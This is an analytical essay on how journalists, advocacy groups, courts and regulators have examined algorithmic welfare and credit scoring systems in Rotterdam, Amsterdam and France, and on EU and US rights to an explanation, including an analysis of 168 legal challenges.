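Welfare agencies have often told people less than lenders or platforms do. From 2017 to 2021, Rotterdam used a machine learning model to score its roughly 30,000 welfare recipients and selected those with the highest scores for investigation, an average of 1,000 a year. Some had to send in bank statements. Officials visited others at home, where they reportedly sifted through laundry and counted toothbrushes. Small errors led to reduced benefits, large repayment demands or no benefits at all.

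People did not know whether the model had picked them. Government-backed auditors criticised the city for this in 2021, according to a WIRED story also carried by the Rainforest Journalism Fund. There was therefore no individual explanation to test.

Lighthouse Reports, an investigative newsroom, published an inspection of the model with WIRED in 2023. Obtaining the material took nearly two years. *It Takes a Small Miracle to Learn Basic Facts About Government Algorithms* (Feathers, 2023) discusses the case. The city handed over the model's training code, a list of its 315 inputs and their importance, internal evaluations, a handbook for data scientists and eventually the trained model. It refused to release the training data, citing privacy, and instead sent a web page with charts of each input. The page's code contained the real records, without names or postcodes.

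The model consists of 500 decision trees, each with up to nine questions. Lighthouse Reports tested the model on the records rather than trying to read up to 4,500 questions. Its reporters made two copies of the records, identical except that everyone was a man in one and a woman in the other, and ran the model on both. They did this for all 315 inputs, and also compared the real groups using the unaltered records.

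The two comparisons can differ a lot. Parents were almost 1.7 times as common among people with high scores as in the data overall. When only parenthood changed, people with one child were over-represented by a factor of just 1.09, so most of the gap came from other characteristics associated with being a parent. Women's average score was 0.01 higher than men's, but changing only gender produced a difference of almost 0.02, because other inputs had partly hidden the effect. In this second comparison, women were 1.25 times as likely as men to score above the threshold.

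Language had a stronger effect. The model flagged 2.22 times as many people when everyone's Dutch was set to poor as when it was set to good. Combining several characteristics widened the gap further. The model was more than five times as likely to flag a migrant mother as a single Dutch man.

A faithful attribution could have revealed part of this. If a young woman had learned that her age and her level of Dutch had raised her score, she could have objected to selection by language, which the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights considers indirect discrimination. But a list of the main reasons could easily omit gender, which had an average effect of 0.02, and she couldn't have learned from her own case that the effect applied to women generally.

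No explanation of her score would have shown her how poorly it predicted violations, either. In the city's evaluations, the model was only 50% better than random selection. Random investigations had found some violation in about 21% of cases, so if "50% better" means 50% more hits, about two-thirds of the people the model selected would have done nothing wrong. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethicist who looked at the model's performance curve for Lighthouse Reports, called it "essentially random guessing".

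The training records also showed that only 52 people in the training data were under 27, when a representative sample would have had about 880. Yet age was by far the most important input, and the model gave young people higher scores. A 25-year-old could have been told accurately that her age had raised her score and still not have known that the model had learned this from so few people like her.

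The inspection also had gaps. The journalists did not know which people in the records had broken the rules, so they could not tell whether the model made more mistakes about women than about men. About half of the training records came from people with a violation, far more than among recipients in general, which affected the threshold the journalists used. Changing one input at a time can also create unlikely people, such as someone over 60 with a toddler. The journalists repeated the tests on artificial records and mostly got similar results.

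van Schie, Candidatu and Huyskes, in *Motherhood in the Datafied Welfare State*, argue that an examination of the input categories could have identified the biases before the city used the system. For language this is convincing, since about 20 of the inputs measured it. It works less well for effects of a particular size. The model also had an input for whether someone was single, which looks just as suspicious on paper, and Lighthouse Reports found that it hardly affected the score.

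The same chapter dates the end of the system to 2023, after the journalists' investigation, but Lighthouse Reports says the city suspended it in 2021. By the journalists' account, the system was already out of use when it was inspected, and the findings came too late to help anyone it had flagged avoid being investigated.

### Amsterdam's readable model

Amsterdam wanted to avoid such problems. Its model, Smart Check, was meant to find welfare applications that needed investigation, with fewer investigations overall and less bias than human caseworkers. The city used an explainable boosting machine, a kind of generalised additive model, which is close to what Rudin recommends. The model had 15 inputs, none of which was gender, nationality or ethnicity, and it sent applications scoring above 0.56 to an investigator.

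Lighthouse Reports asked for the records in early 2023 and received documents and code almost immediately. According to the investigation it published with MIT Technology Review and Trouw, the city disclosed several versions of the model. Privacy law prevented the city from sharing individual applications, so the journalists designed tests, and the city ran them and returned totals for eight demographic divisions.

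The tests began with applications from 2021 and 2022. Experts had reinvestigated the ones the model flagged, without consequences for the applicants. Lighthouse Reports shows how the result for the first version depends on the measure:

| Measure | Dutch applicants | Non-Dutch applicants |
|---|---|---|
| Flagged, as a share of all applicants | 34.6% | 53.0% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of all applicants | 13.7% | 17.7% |
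| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those who needed no investigation | 25.9% | 43.9% |
| Wrongly flagged, as a share of those flagged | 39.6% | 33.3% |

By most of these measures, non-Dutch applicants fared worse under the model, but a flag against a Dutch applicant was more likely to be wrong. If the groups really differ in how often their applications need investigation, no imperfect model can equalise all four measures. The city chose to equalise the share of all applicants in each group who were wrongly flagged, on the grounds that a needless investigation does harm. It changed the weights of training records according to whether the applicant had a Western nationality, and most of the difference disappeared, but the difference for full-time parents grew.

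In the summer of 2023 the city used the adjusted model on real applications, and the bias reversed. The model was now more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants, and 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men. It also led to more investigations without finding noticeably more applications that warranted one. The city announced in November that it was shelving the pilot.

An explanation of any single flag could have been complete and correct, because the model was readable and had only 15 inputs. It still would not have revealed the reversal, which depended on who applied that summer and whom the investigators later cleared. The model contains neither fact, so reading all its curves was not enough to predict who would bear the mistakes. This doesn't count against readable models, since finding the reversal in a black box would have required the same outcome data.

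The Algorithm Register's *Researchworthiness* entry, on the official Dutch website for government algorithms, describes Smart Check only as a tool that helps staff decide whether to investigate an application. The entry was last changed in September 2025, two years after the system went out of use, so it may not match what applicants could read during the pilot. Such a general description also gives an applicant nothing to check in her own file.

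Lighthouse Reports depended on the city for its numbers. It saw no sign that anyone had altered them, and they mostly agreed with internal reports. But the city could not reproduce its original split between training and test data, and some figures for the adjusted model differed from those in the city's published bias report by more than rounding could explain. So even a cooperative organisation may be unable to repeat its own analysis, which is a problem for any right to have an old decision rerun.

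### France's family benefits score

CNAF, France's national family benefits fund, uses a score to choose which households to check. La Quadrature du Net, a digital rights group that campaigns against the system, reports in *CNAF's discriminatory scoring algorithm* (2026) that the fund produces more than 13 million scores a month, based on data about more than 32 million people. Most of what outsiders know about the system comes from the group's work.

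The director of one local office (CAF) said that the algorithm was neutral and even "the opposite of discrimination", since nobody could explain why it targeted a file. In a set of public answers, the organisation also said that the highest scores did not always belong to the poorest people, because the score also used non-financial data.

To check such claims, the group asked for the code. La Quadrature du Net's *Scoring of welfare beneficiaries* (November 2023) describes CAF's response. CAF objected that fraudsters could use the criteria to prepare their files, then sent code with nearly all the input names blacked out. It eventually released the version used from 2010 to 2014, with six names still hidden, and the version used from 2014 to 2018, with three still hidden. It refused to release the version then in use.

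This code was more informative than Rotterdam's training code because it included the weights. According to a question in the Assemblée nationale, the lower house of the French parliament, each characteristic has a weight between −0.81 and +0.89, and the program adds these up and converts the sum into a score between 0 and 1. Anyone with the formula can therefore recalculate a score.

La Quadrature du Net invented five families with two children each and varied only their work, income, benefits, marital status or disability. Well-off families scored close to zero. Families on minimum income benefits scored much higher, as did families where a parent with a disability was working. The group also found that single parents scored higher, although the code had no input for single parenthood. Other inputs can reflect it indirectly. For example, the number of months worked in a year can reach 24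 for a couple but only 12 for a single parent.

The public answer about poor people was therefore true but misleading. Income was not the only input, but many of the others were also associated with a low or unstable income. Moving house could lead to a check for a poor household but would hardly matter for a well-off one, whose score started near zero. The group warns that it had to guess many values for its invented families and that the scores are only indicative. It did not have real records, so it could show how the formula treated a type of family but not how many such families CAF had checked.

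### The inspection of 2026

In October 2024, La Quadrature du Net and 14 other organisations challenged the score before the Conseil d'État, the highest French administrative court. On 15 January 2026, while the case was pending, CNAF published the full code of a new model it had started using that month. La Quadrature du Net's *Mémoire en observations* (2026), a brief filed two weeks later, examines that code. The brief gives one side's view, but the weights in it come from the code CNAF published.

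The new model calculates one score for months when CNAF filled in a household's income automatically and another for months when it did not, then combines the two. The brief gives odds ratios, which multiply the odds (the chance that something is true divided by the chance that it isn't). A ratio above 1 raises the score.

| Characteristic of the household | Odds ratio, income not pre-filled | Odds ratio, income pre-filled |
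|---|---|---|
| Partner does not work | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Child over 19 | 1.5 | 2.1 |
| Benefits above €1,400 a month | 1.9 | 2.9 |
| In-work benefit above €250 a month | 2.7 | 2.6 |
| Income of twice the minimum wage | 0.5 | 0.4 |

In the first of these models, a household that would otherwise score 0.10 (odds of 1 to 9) scores 0.28 if one partner doesn't work and the other gets more than €250 in in-work benefit, because together these multiply the odds by 1.3 × 2.7 = 3.51. With the published code, an expert could do this calculation for any family willing to share its records, and the result would be more reliable than a list of the main reasons.

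She still couldn't tell the family whether 0.28 was high enough to trigger a check. Officials work through a list in order of score, so the answer depends on other households' scores. A counterfactual such as "you would not have been checked if your partner had worked" would therefore hold only for the month in question. In 2021 the score led to 254,158 checks among 13.66 million households, or about 1.9%. According to minutes of CNAF's ethics committee quoted in the brief, officials check nearly all the files in the top 1%. CNAF says that the officials do not see the scores, so the official doing the check may know no more about the reasons for it than the family does.

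The brief also uses an internal CNAF study from October 2025 that compared households in the top 5% of scores with all recipients. Single parents, particularly women, and people from outside the EU were over-represented in the top group. Nationality is not among the inputs that the plaintiffs object to in the published code. Finding this pattern required the scores of the whole population, together with facts about people that the plaintiffs do not find in the formula. Neither reading the code nor an honest explanation of one score would have revealed it.

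CNAF disputes this reading. According to the brief, it calls its own study unreliable and argues that the criteria are indispensable for calculating benefits. It accepts that its targeting "by construction" tends to involve low-income households more, but adds that random checks, or checks on the largest payments, would put pressure on other groups. The plaintiffs answer that using a criterion to calculate a payment differs from using it to select people for investigation. Inspecting the weights can't settle this argument, because it is about what the system is for. La Quadrature du Net made a similar point in 2023, when it said that a system designed to find overpayments will find people on complicated benefits, where mistakes are common, whichever inputs its designers choose.

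In 2023 the group could read only versions that CAF had stopped using by 2018. In 2026 it could read the current version, but its lawsuit concerned a decision made when the 2018 model was in use, and CNAF had still not released that model when the group filed its brief. A household that was checked in 2024 still could not recalculate its score. Five days after publishing the new code, CNAF filed a brief that continued to defend the secrecy of the code and, according to the plaintiffs, did not mention the publication.

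### Whether source code is needed, and whether it is enough

*Accountable Algorithms*, a 2017 law review article by Kroll and colleagues, argues that disclosing source code is neither necessary nor sufficient for holding an algorithm to account.

Disclosing source code is insufficient for several reasons. Even experts often can't predict what a long program will do by reading it, and no general method can determine some properties of a program from its code. In machine learning, the training code is mostly standard, and the rule that affects people comes from the data. A program may also use random numbers or information from its surroundings, so rerunning it can give a different result. Disclosing code also does not prove that the organisation used it for a particular decision.

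The claim that disclosure is unnecessary rests on cryptographic commitments and proofs of the kind used in *ExpProof*, which could let a decision-maker show that it had followed its rule in each decision without revealing the rule. Kroll and colleagues also object that disclosure can expose trade secrets, compromise privacy and help people game the rule.

The three welfare systems support the first half of the argument fairly well. With only the training code, the journalists in Rotterdam would have known how the city built its model but not that it penalised people for speaking poor Dutch. The code contained a script to test for bias by gender, age, district and relationship status, which would have reassured a reader, but the city confirmed that it had never used the script. In Amsterdam, the code, the model and the documents together did not show what would happen in the pilot.

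France is a partial exception. Its formula adds up coefficients, so code that includes them is the entire rule, and reading it was enough to establish that certain benefits raised a household's score. How much people can learn this way depends heavily on the size and type of the model. Few people could do the same with 500 decision trees, and reading the weights of a large language model one by one would tell them practically nothing.

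The Rotterdam journalists had internal access to the model and used it almost entirely to run queries. With the model file, they could run unlimited queries in private, and they took realistic test cases from the leaked records. An unlimited query service would have worked about as well, if they could have trusted that it ran the same model. Laboratory comparisons of different levels of access also suggest that queries work about as well as internal access for measuring gaps between groups.

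The second half of the argument fits the cases less well, although outsiders could have found Amsterdam's bias from the totals alone, without the code. The cryptographic alternative mainly guarantees that everyone faces the same rule. As far as anyone has shown, Rotterdam and CNAF did apply the same rule to everyone, and the complaint was about the rule itself. An agency could also prove in advance that its rule had some further property, such as ignoring language, but somebody has to ask for that property first. In Rotterdam, the list of inputs and the tests suggested what to ask for.

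Cryptography would have helped most in showing that the disclosed version was the one used. A household can't verify from the French disclosures that the published program produced its score. If CNAF had published a cryptographic commitment each time it changed the model, this would have established which version applied in which month, even while the code stayed secret. Rotterdam would have needed one commitment a year, since it retrained its model annually. Lighthouse Reports examined Rotterdam's version from 2020 and 2021. Only 70% of the inputs were the same as in the version from 2017 and 2018, so someone investigated in 2018 can't assume that the findings apply to her.

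### Which systems outsiders get to see

The problems found in these three systems don't show that most welfare algorithms discriminate, because the systems were not a random sample. Lighthouse Reports (2023) made more than 100 requests for records in a dozen countries, and chose Rotterdam because it was the only one of dozens of cities to provide so much material, not because its system was unusual. Journalists also have more reason to publish when they find something wrong.

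The bias may also go the other way. Amsterdam responded quickly, and the reporters concluded from its documents that it was forthcoming because it had worked hard to make its model fair. Agencies that refused may have had more to hide, or may have had stricter legal advice. Rotterdam's director of income said the city had wanted to be open and to learn from others. The city did learn something, but it declined to share details of the next model it was building.

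Credit scoring is even harder to judge, because private lenders don't have to answer public records requests. Outsiders learn about lenders' notices mainly from tests of tools and from the companies that sell them. If each applicant sees only her own notice, a lender could regularly cite the wrong reason for years without anyone outside the company finding out.

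## The law on explanation and the record of challenges

One customer in Austria found out that a company had probably given her a false account of her credit score. A mobile phone operator refused her a contract costing €10 a month because Dun & Bradstreet, a credit assessment company, had automatically rated her as not creditworthy. When she asked how it had reached this result, the company said it had given certain social and demographic data equal weight and sent her a score that suggested very good credit, which could hardly have been the assessment behind the refusal.

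The customer, whom the judgments call CK, complained to the Austrian data protection authority and then went to court. Her case led to *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025), the main European ruling on what an explanation has to achieve, from the Court of Justice of the European Union.

### What an explanation has to achieve under the GDPR

Article 22 of the GDPR restricts decisions that rest solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects on someone. If a company makes such a decision because a contract requires it or the person has consented, she can ask for a human to intervene, give her view and contest the decision. Article 15 entitles her to "meaningful information about the logic involved".

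The Court held that the main purpose of this information is to let people use those rights. The company must therefore explain, concisely and in plain language, the procedure and principles it "actually applied" to the person's data. In effect, the explanation must be faithful, so a clear and plausible account of equal weights is not enough if the company did something else.

An expert appointed by the Vienna court wanted Dun & Bradstreet to disclose its formula, the value it gave CK for each factor, and the ranges of data that would have produced the same value. The expert also wanted a list of other people's scores from the six months before and after CK's, so that CK could check the company's answer. The Court of Justice did not adopt these demands. It said that neither a complex formula nor a detailed description of every step would be a concise and intelligible explanation. For a credit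 profile, it might be enough to tell CK how far different data would have changed the result.

That sounds much like a counterfactual explanation. The judgment leaves open who chooses which data to vary, so Ana's lender could still choose her income. The objection to formulas is also weaker for a rule like her lender's, which is one line of arithmetic. Handing over that rule with a one-sentence introduction would arguably be both an explanation and a disclosure.

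Ana would do better to use another part of Article 15, which entitles her to a copy of her personal data. The Court pointed out that this right, not the right to an explanation, lets people check that their data are correct. In the EU, Ana could ask for her file, find the old address and demand a correction without learning anything about the model. This answers part of Stewart's complaint that the GDPR in practice yields only explanations. But her former neighbours, whose files are accurate, still depend on the explanation.

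Companies often refuse to explain more because of trade secrets. Under the ruling, a company that makes this objection must give the information to a regulator or court, which weighs the interests in each case and decides how much the person asking may see. A country can't have a general rule that denies access to trade secrets, as Austria did. The regulator or court can therefore compare the explanation with the real system, which CK could not do herself.

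Courts have begun to rule on what companies must disclose. According to the law firm BarentsKrans, a Dutch appeal court weighed the trade secrets of X, the social media platform, against a user's right to his data. It granted him nearly everything except employees' names and the exact times of actions. *Explaining automated decision-making* (Rijo, 2026) reports that in May 2025 an Austrian court applied the Dun & Bradstreet ruling and gave a credit agency four weeks to supply proper information.

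But this protection is slow and depends on people complaining. An Austrian federal court decided in October 2019 that Dun & Bradstreet had not told CK enough. The company disclosed nothing more, the city of Vienna declined to enforce the decision, and the Court of Justice ruled more than five years later. Few people would pursue a dispute over a €10 phone contract for that long, and many don't know that they could. In a Dutch survey in PPC Land's *Most Dutch people do not know their rights when algorithms decide* (2026), nearly two in five respondents were unaware of their right to human intervention.

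The Dutch data protection authority proposed more detailed rules in a draft of April 2026, which Hogan Lovells' *Dutch DPA draft guidelines on the right to explanation in ADM* (2026) summarises. Organisations would give everyone a general description of the process, and anyone who asked would get a personal explanation with the data used, the weight of each factor in their case and any intermediate scores. The draft accepts attributions and counterfactuals but warns that organisations may need to add to them. An organisation that held something back to protect a secret or stop people gaming the system would have to tell the person so and explain why, so Ana would at least know that her letter was incomplete.

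### Which decisions the laws cover

The right to an explanation under the GDPR applies only to certain decisions, so companies have a reason to argue that theirs are not covered. A credit agency could say that it only calculates scores and the lender decides, while the lender could say that the score came from someone else. The Court of Justice largely closed this gap in December 2023 in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. It held that producing a score is itself an automated decision if the company that receives it "draws strongly" on it. In November 2025 a German administrative court ordered SCHUFA to explain how it had calculated individual scores, according to PPC Land's *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking* (2026).

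A company can also say that a person made the decision. European regulators have long held that the person's involvement must be more than "a token review", but applicants rarely know what happened inside the company. A genuine review by a loan officer also takes the case outside Article 22, even if the score strongly influenced her.

Two newer EU laws cover such mixed decisions. Article 18(8) of the Consumer Credit Directive, applicable since 20 November 2026, concerns any credit check that involves automated processing of personal data. Consumers can ask the lender for a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the processing. They can then respond to the explanation and request a review of both the assessment and the decision. The directive has not applied long enough for anyone to know whether lenders' reviews change many decisions.

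Article 86 of the AI Act covers decisions based on certain high-risk systems, including credit scoring. It requires the organisation that uses the system to give the affected person "clear and meaningful explanations" of the system's role and the main elements of the decision, so that she can exercise rights such as contesting it (Sovrano, Vilone and Lognoul, 2026, *Assessing Model-Agnostic XAI Methods against EU AI Act Explainability Requirements*).

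It is less clear when people can start to use Article 86. Most of the Act was due to apply from 2 August 2026, but an amending law, the Digital Omnibus on AI, entered into force on 27 July, according to Lewis Silkin's *The Digital Omnibus on AI enters into force today* (2026). Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* explains that this law postponed the rules for high-risk systems in areas such as employment, education and essential services until 2 December 2027. Article 86 concerns these systems but is outside the chapter that contains most of the duties for them, so a lawyer could argue that it already applies, though a refused applicant would be unwise to rely on that argument.

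| Law | Decisions covered | What the affected person can ask for |
|---|---|---|
| GDPR, access to data | Any use of her personal data | A copy of the data |
| GDPR, automated decisions | Fully automated, with significant effects | An explanation; usually also human review |
| Consumer Credit Directive, Article 18(8) | Credit checks that involve automated processing | An explanation, a chance to respond and a review |
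| AI Act, Article 86 | Decisions based on listed high-risk systems | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |
| US Regulation B | Credit refusals, automated or not | The main reasons |
| US Fair Credit Reporting Act | Decisions based on a credit report | The report, and correction of errors in it |

The European rules may also weaken. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed rewriting Article 22 as a list of conditions under which companies may automate decisions. PPC Land notes that the proposal would let a company fully automate a decision even when a human could have made it. The United Kingdom has already relaxed its version, and since February 2026 has allowed most significant automated decisions, subject to safeguards.

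### Credit notices in the United States

US law is narrower in content but easier to invoke. The Equal Credit Opportunity Act and Regulation B entitle an applicant refused credit to the main reasons, whether a person or a program decided, so she doesn't have to prove that the decision was automated. Both bind lenders even if the regulator changes or withdraws its guidance on AI.

In return, she learns less and, as Stewart objects, can't check the lender's assessment. But she can dispute errors in her credit report. Stewart puts disputes at about 8 million a year among 200 million consumers with active credit, or 4%. This suggests that many people will challenge data when there is a simple procedure, although it doesn't show how many get a proper answer. In a case that is still open, the US consumer finance regulator has accused Experian, a large credit agency, of conducting sham investigations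 of disputes.

This procedure might not help Ana. If her old address is only in the lender's own records, she has nothing to dispute with the credit agency, and US federal law gives her no general right to see the lender's file. Her best chance of finding the error would be a notice that mentions "area of residence". In the EU she could find it even if the notice mentioned only her income.

### Whether explanation methods meet these duties

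A lender that has to explain a complex model will probably use one of the standard methods. Sovrano and colleagues assessed how well ten of them fit the AI Act. They read the Act's binding provisions and the non-binding passages that help interpret them to determine whether each duty calls for explanations that are faithful, robust or of a certain complexity. They then scored the methods from 1 to 5 on seven more specific properties. ChatGPT proposed the initial scores, and the researchers revised all of them after reviewing the literature.

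| Method | Names only inputs that mattered | Leaves out no input that mattered | Gives similar explanations for similar cases | Resists manipulation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SHAP | 5 | 5 | 4 | 4 |
| LIME | 2 | 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Anchors | 4 | 3 | 1 | 3 |
| DiCE (counterfactuals) | 5 | 3 | 1 | 4 |

The stability scores of 1 matter legally as well as technically, because a lender can rerun an unstable method until it produces a reason the lender likes. An explanation chosen this way seems unlikely to serve the purpose the Court of Justice described, even if every explanation the method produced were true.

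SHAP's score of 5 for leaving nothing out looks generous. Bilodeau and colleagues proved that a zero attribution can hide an input's effect, and the lender's choice of reference group can hide it too. Sovrano and colleagues say the top scores apply to exact SHAP values and that approximations may be less faithful. They also warn that the scores only compare these methods with one another and do not prove compliance.

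More basically, none of the seven properties measures whether the recipient could use the explanation to contest a decision. A counterfactual about Ana's income could score well on them and still give her nothing to challenge. The legal experts whom State and colleagues interviewed judged explanations by what the person could do with them, which is closer to the Court's test. A lender is therefore unlikely to comply just by choosing the right method. It would also need to show people their data and have someone who can answer questions about the rule.

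### How 168 challenges ended

Legal rights matter only if people can win with them. Stewart collected 168 challenges to algorithmic systems from 2012 to 2025, about four-fifths of them in the United States, and recorded how much evidence about the system each challenger had. "Full" access meant the input data, the outputs, and either the system's logic or enough comparable cases to argue from. "Partial" access meant the outputs or patterns in them. A challenge succeeded if it led to a judgment, an order, a formal finding by a regulator or a settlement of at least $50,000. Forty-eight cases were still open, and the other 120 ended as follows:

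| Evidence about the system | Succeeded | Failed | Success rate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 45 | 6 | 88% |
| Partial | 56 | 2 | 97% |
| None | 1 | 10 | 9% |

Of the 109 challenges with at least some evidence, 101 succeeded, compared with 1 of the 11 without any. The only success without evidence came in California, where the state reversed mass lockouts from unemployment benefits after a public outcry.

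These figures probably overstate what access achieves. Lawyers turn down cases they can't prove, judges may be more willing to order disclosure when a claim looks strong, and companies tend to settle once damaging documents come out. Stewart accepts that this selection almost certainly explains part of the pattern and does not claim that access causes success. Government agencies, which have investigators and legal powers that individuals lack, had evidence in every resolved case they brought.

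Stewart's method of classifying cases also accounts for part of the result. In borderline cases, Stewart recorded partial access if the challengers could make a specific, testable claim, such as that a system penalised applicants over 50, and no access if they could say only that it was biased. Suppose 100 borderline challengers have obtained no records. Half make a specific claim and win 80% of the time, and half make a vague one and win 10% of the time. Stewart's rule would record partial access for the first half, so access would appear to raise the success rate from 10% to 80% even though neither half had any.

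This can't explain the whole difference, because the rule doesn't affect cases with full access, which also succeeded far more often than cases with none. But Stewart classified all the cases alone. Stewart rechecked 50 of them two weeks later and made the same judgment about access in 47, so the judgments were consistent, though another researcher might have made different ones.

The counts are also uncertain. Stewart's appendix lists 14 cases without evidence, of which 1 succeeded, and 101 with some, of which 94 succeeded. Three failed cases, about Redfin's home listings, Macy's loss prevention and LinkedIn's salary estimates, match the difference between these 14 cases and the 11 in the main text. The main text describes the three as failures despite access, but the appendix lists them as cases without access. The success rates hardly change, at 7% and 93%, but one group is so small that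 the classification of a few cases matters.

Some failures had little to do with evidence. Of the 13 failed challenges without access listed in the appendix, three were disputes with Uber or Lyft that ended because of arbitration clauses, which keep a case out of court, and two were complaints on which a US regulator took no action. Some successes are only loosely related to decisions about people, such as a case about Grubhub's hidden fees and one about false claims for a "robot lawyer".

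Evidence also can't help if the law doesn't recognise the claim. All six challenges that failed with full access were against online platforms, and Stewart attributes the failures to Section 230, a US law that protects platforms from liability for what users post. The label "full access" is doubtful for these cases, since courts dismissed most of them before the plaintiffs could demand internal documents.

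Stewart also tested whether better explanations helped. When challengers had access to evidence, they succeeded 92% to 94% of the time, whether the organisation had explained its decision well, partly or not at all. Without access, all four challengers who had received detailed explanations lost. This fits the view that explanations alone are of little use in court, but four cases are very few. Even if such challengers won half the time, all four would lose one time in 16.

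### What decided particular cases

Eric Loomis challenged his prison sentence in Wisconsin because the judge had seen a risk score from COMPAS, a commercial program with a secret formula. The state's supreme court ruled against him in 2016, reasoning that he could check the answers and public records that went into the score, and that the judge had other grounds for the sentence. The court required future scores to come with warnings about the program's limits.

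Loomis could therefore check his data for errors, but he could not tell from his own file whether the program weighed the data sensibly. The court's answer might have been adequate for someone with a wrong entry in his record, but Loomis objected to the program's rule for weighing the data.

Teachers in Houston had a similar problem but a better result. Their school district evaluated them using scores from a private company's software and could dismiss those with low scores. The company kept its equations and source code secret. In 2017 a federal judge allowed the teachers' due process claim to go to trial because they had no meaningful way to check that their scores were correct. The district had also said it could not correct one teacher's score alone, since rerunning the analysis could change everyone else's. The district settled and agreed not to dismiss teachers based on scores they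 could not verify.

Stewart's collection does not include this case, which would count against the pattern. The teachers won a settlement largely because they had no access to the algorithm, and that secrecy was their best argument. Their claim was stronger than Loomis's partly because they could lose their jobs over a low score, whereas the Wisconsin court treated Loomis's score as one consideration among several.

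Idaho cut the care budgets of adults with developmental disabilities and at first refused to disclose its formula, calling it a trade secret. After a court ordered disclosure, the plaintiffs' side found that the state had built the formula from flawed and incomplete records. The court ruled in 2016 that the state's method violated due process. Even a perfectly faithful explanation of one person's budget would have listed her needs and the money allowed for each, but not where those amounts came from. Arkansas lost a similar case over home care hours, in which scrutiny showed that the state's program handled cerebral palsy incorrectly.

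None of this was needed to raise suspicion about iTutorGroup, a company that hired English tutors online. According to the complaint by the US Equal Employment Opportunity Commission, the company rejected an applicant, then offered her an interview when she applied again with a later date of birth and otherwise identical details. Stewart, however, attributes the success of the case to patterns across many applicants. The company had programmed its software to reject women aged 55 or over and men aged 60 or over. It settled in 2023 for $365,000.

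Her second application was in effect an unauthorised what-if query. It worked well because age alone decided the result and the software gave consistent results. It also required an applicant who already suspected that her age was the reason and was willing to give a false date of birth. The commission then had to establish that the rule had affected more than 200 other applicants, which a single pair of applications could not show.

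The Uber drivers' claim under Article 22 of the GDPR depended on whether a human had taken part in the decisions to deactivate their accounts. Neither an explanation of the software nor any number of queries to it could establish that.

The drivers had mixed results in court at first. In 2021 a court in Amsterdam accepted Uber's claim that its staff had been involved in deactivating several drivers, but in 2023 an appeal court found that Uber had not shown that their role was more than symbolic. The drivers could not observe what Uber's staff did, so the outcome depended heavily on how much proof the judges required from Uber.

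More than 170 Uber drivers in France had complained through a human rights group, the Ligue des droits de l'Homme. According to *Automated decisions* (2026), a notice from the French data protection authority, CNIL, the complaint dates from 2020 and went to the Dutch authority because Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam. The Dutch authority found that Uber's systems, with no human intervention, had temporarily deactivated drivers flagged for suspected fraud and had temporarily or permanently deactivated drivers with low customer ratings.

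In August 2026 the Dutch authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for these decisions and for not telling drivers enough about them. The incidents took place between 2018 and 2022, and Uber has since stopped the practice, according to the European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*. The fine is 1.85% of Uber's 2025 worldwide turnover, and the legal maximum is 4%.

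Uber has appealed the fine. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis which found that close to 40% of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled by courts or were being challenged by companies. Even if Uber's fine stands, it won't replace the income drivers lost while their accounts were blocked. They would have to claim compensation separately, in some cases for a deactivation eight years ago.
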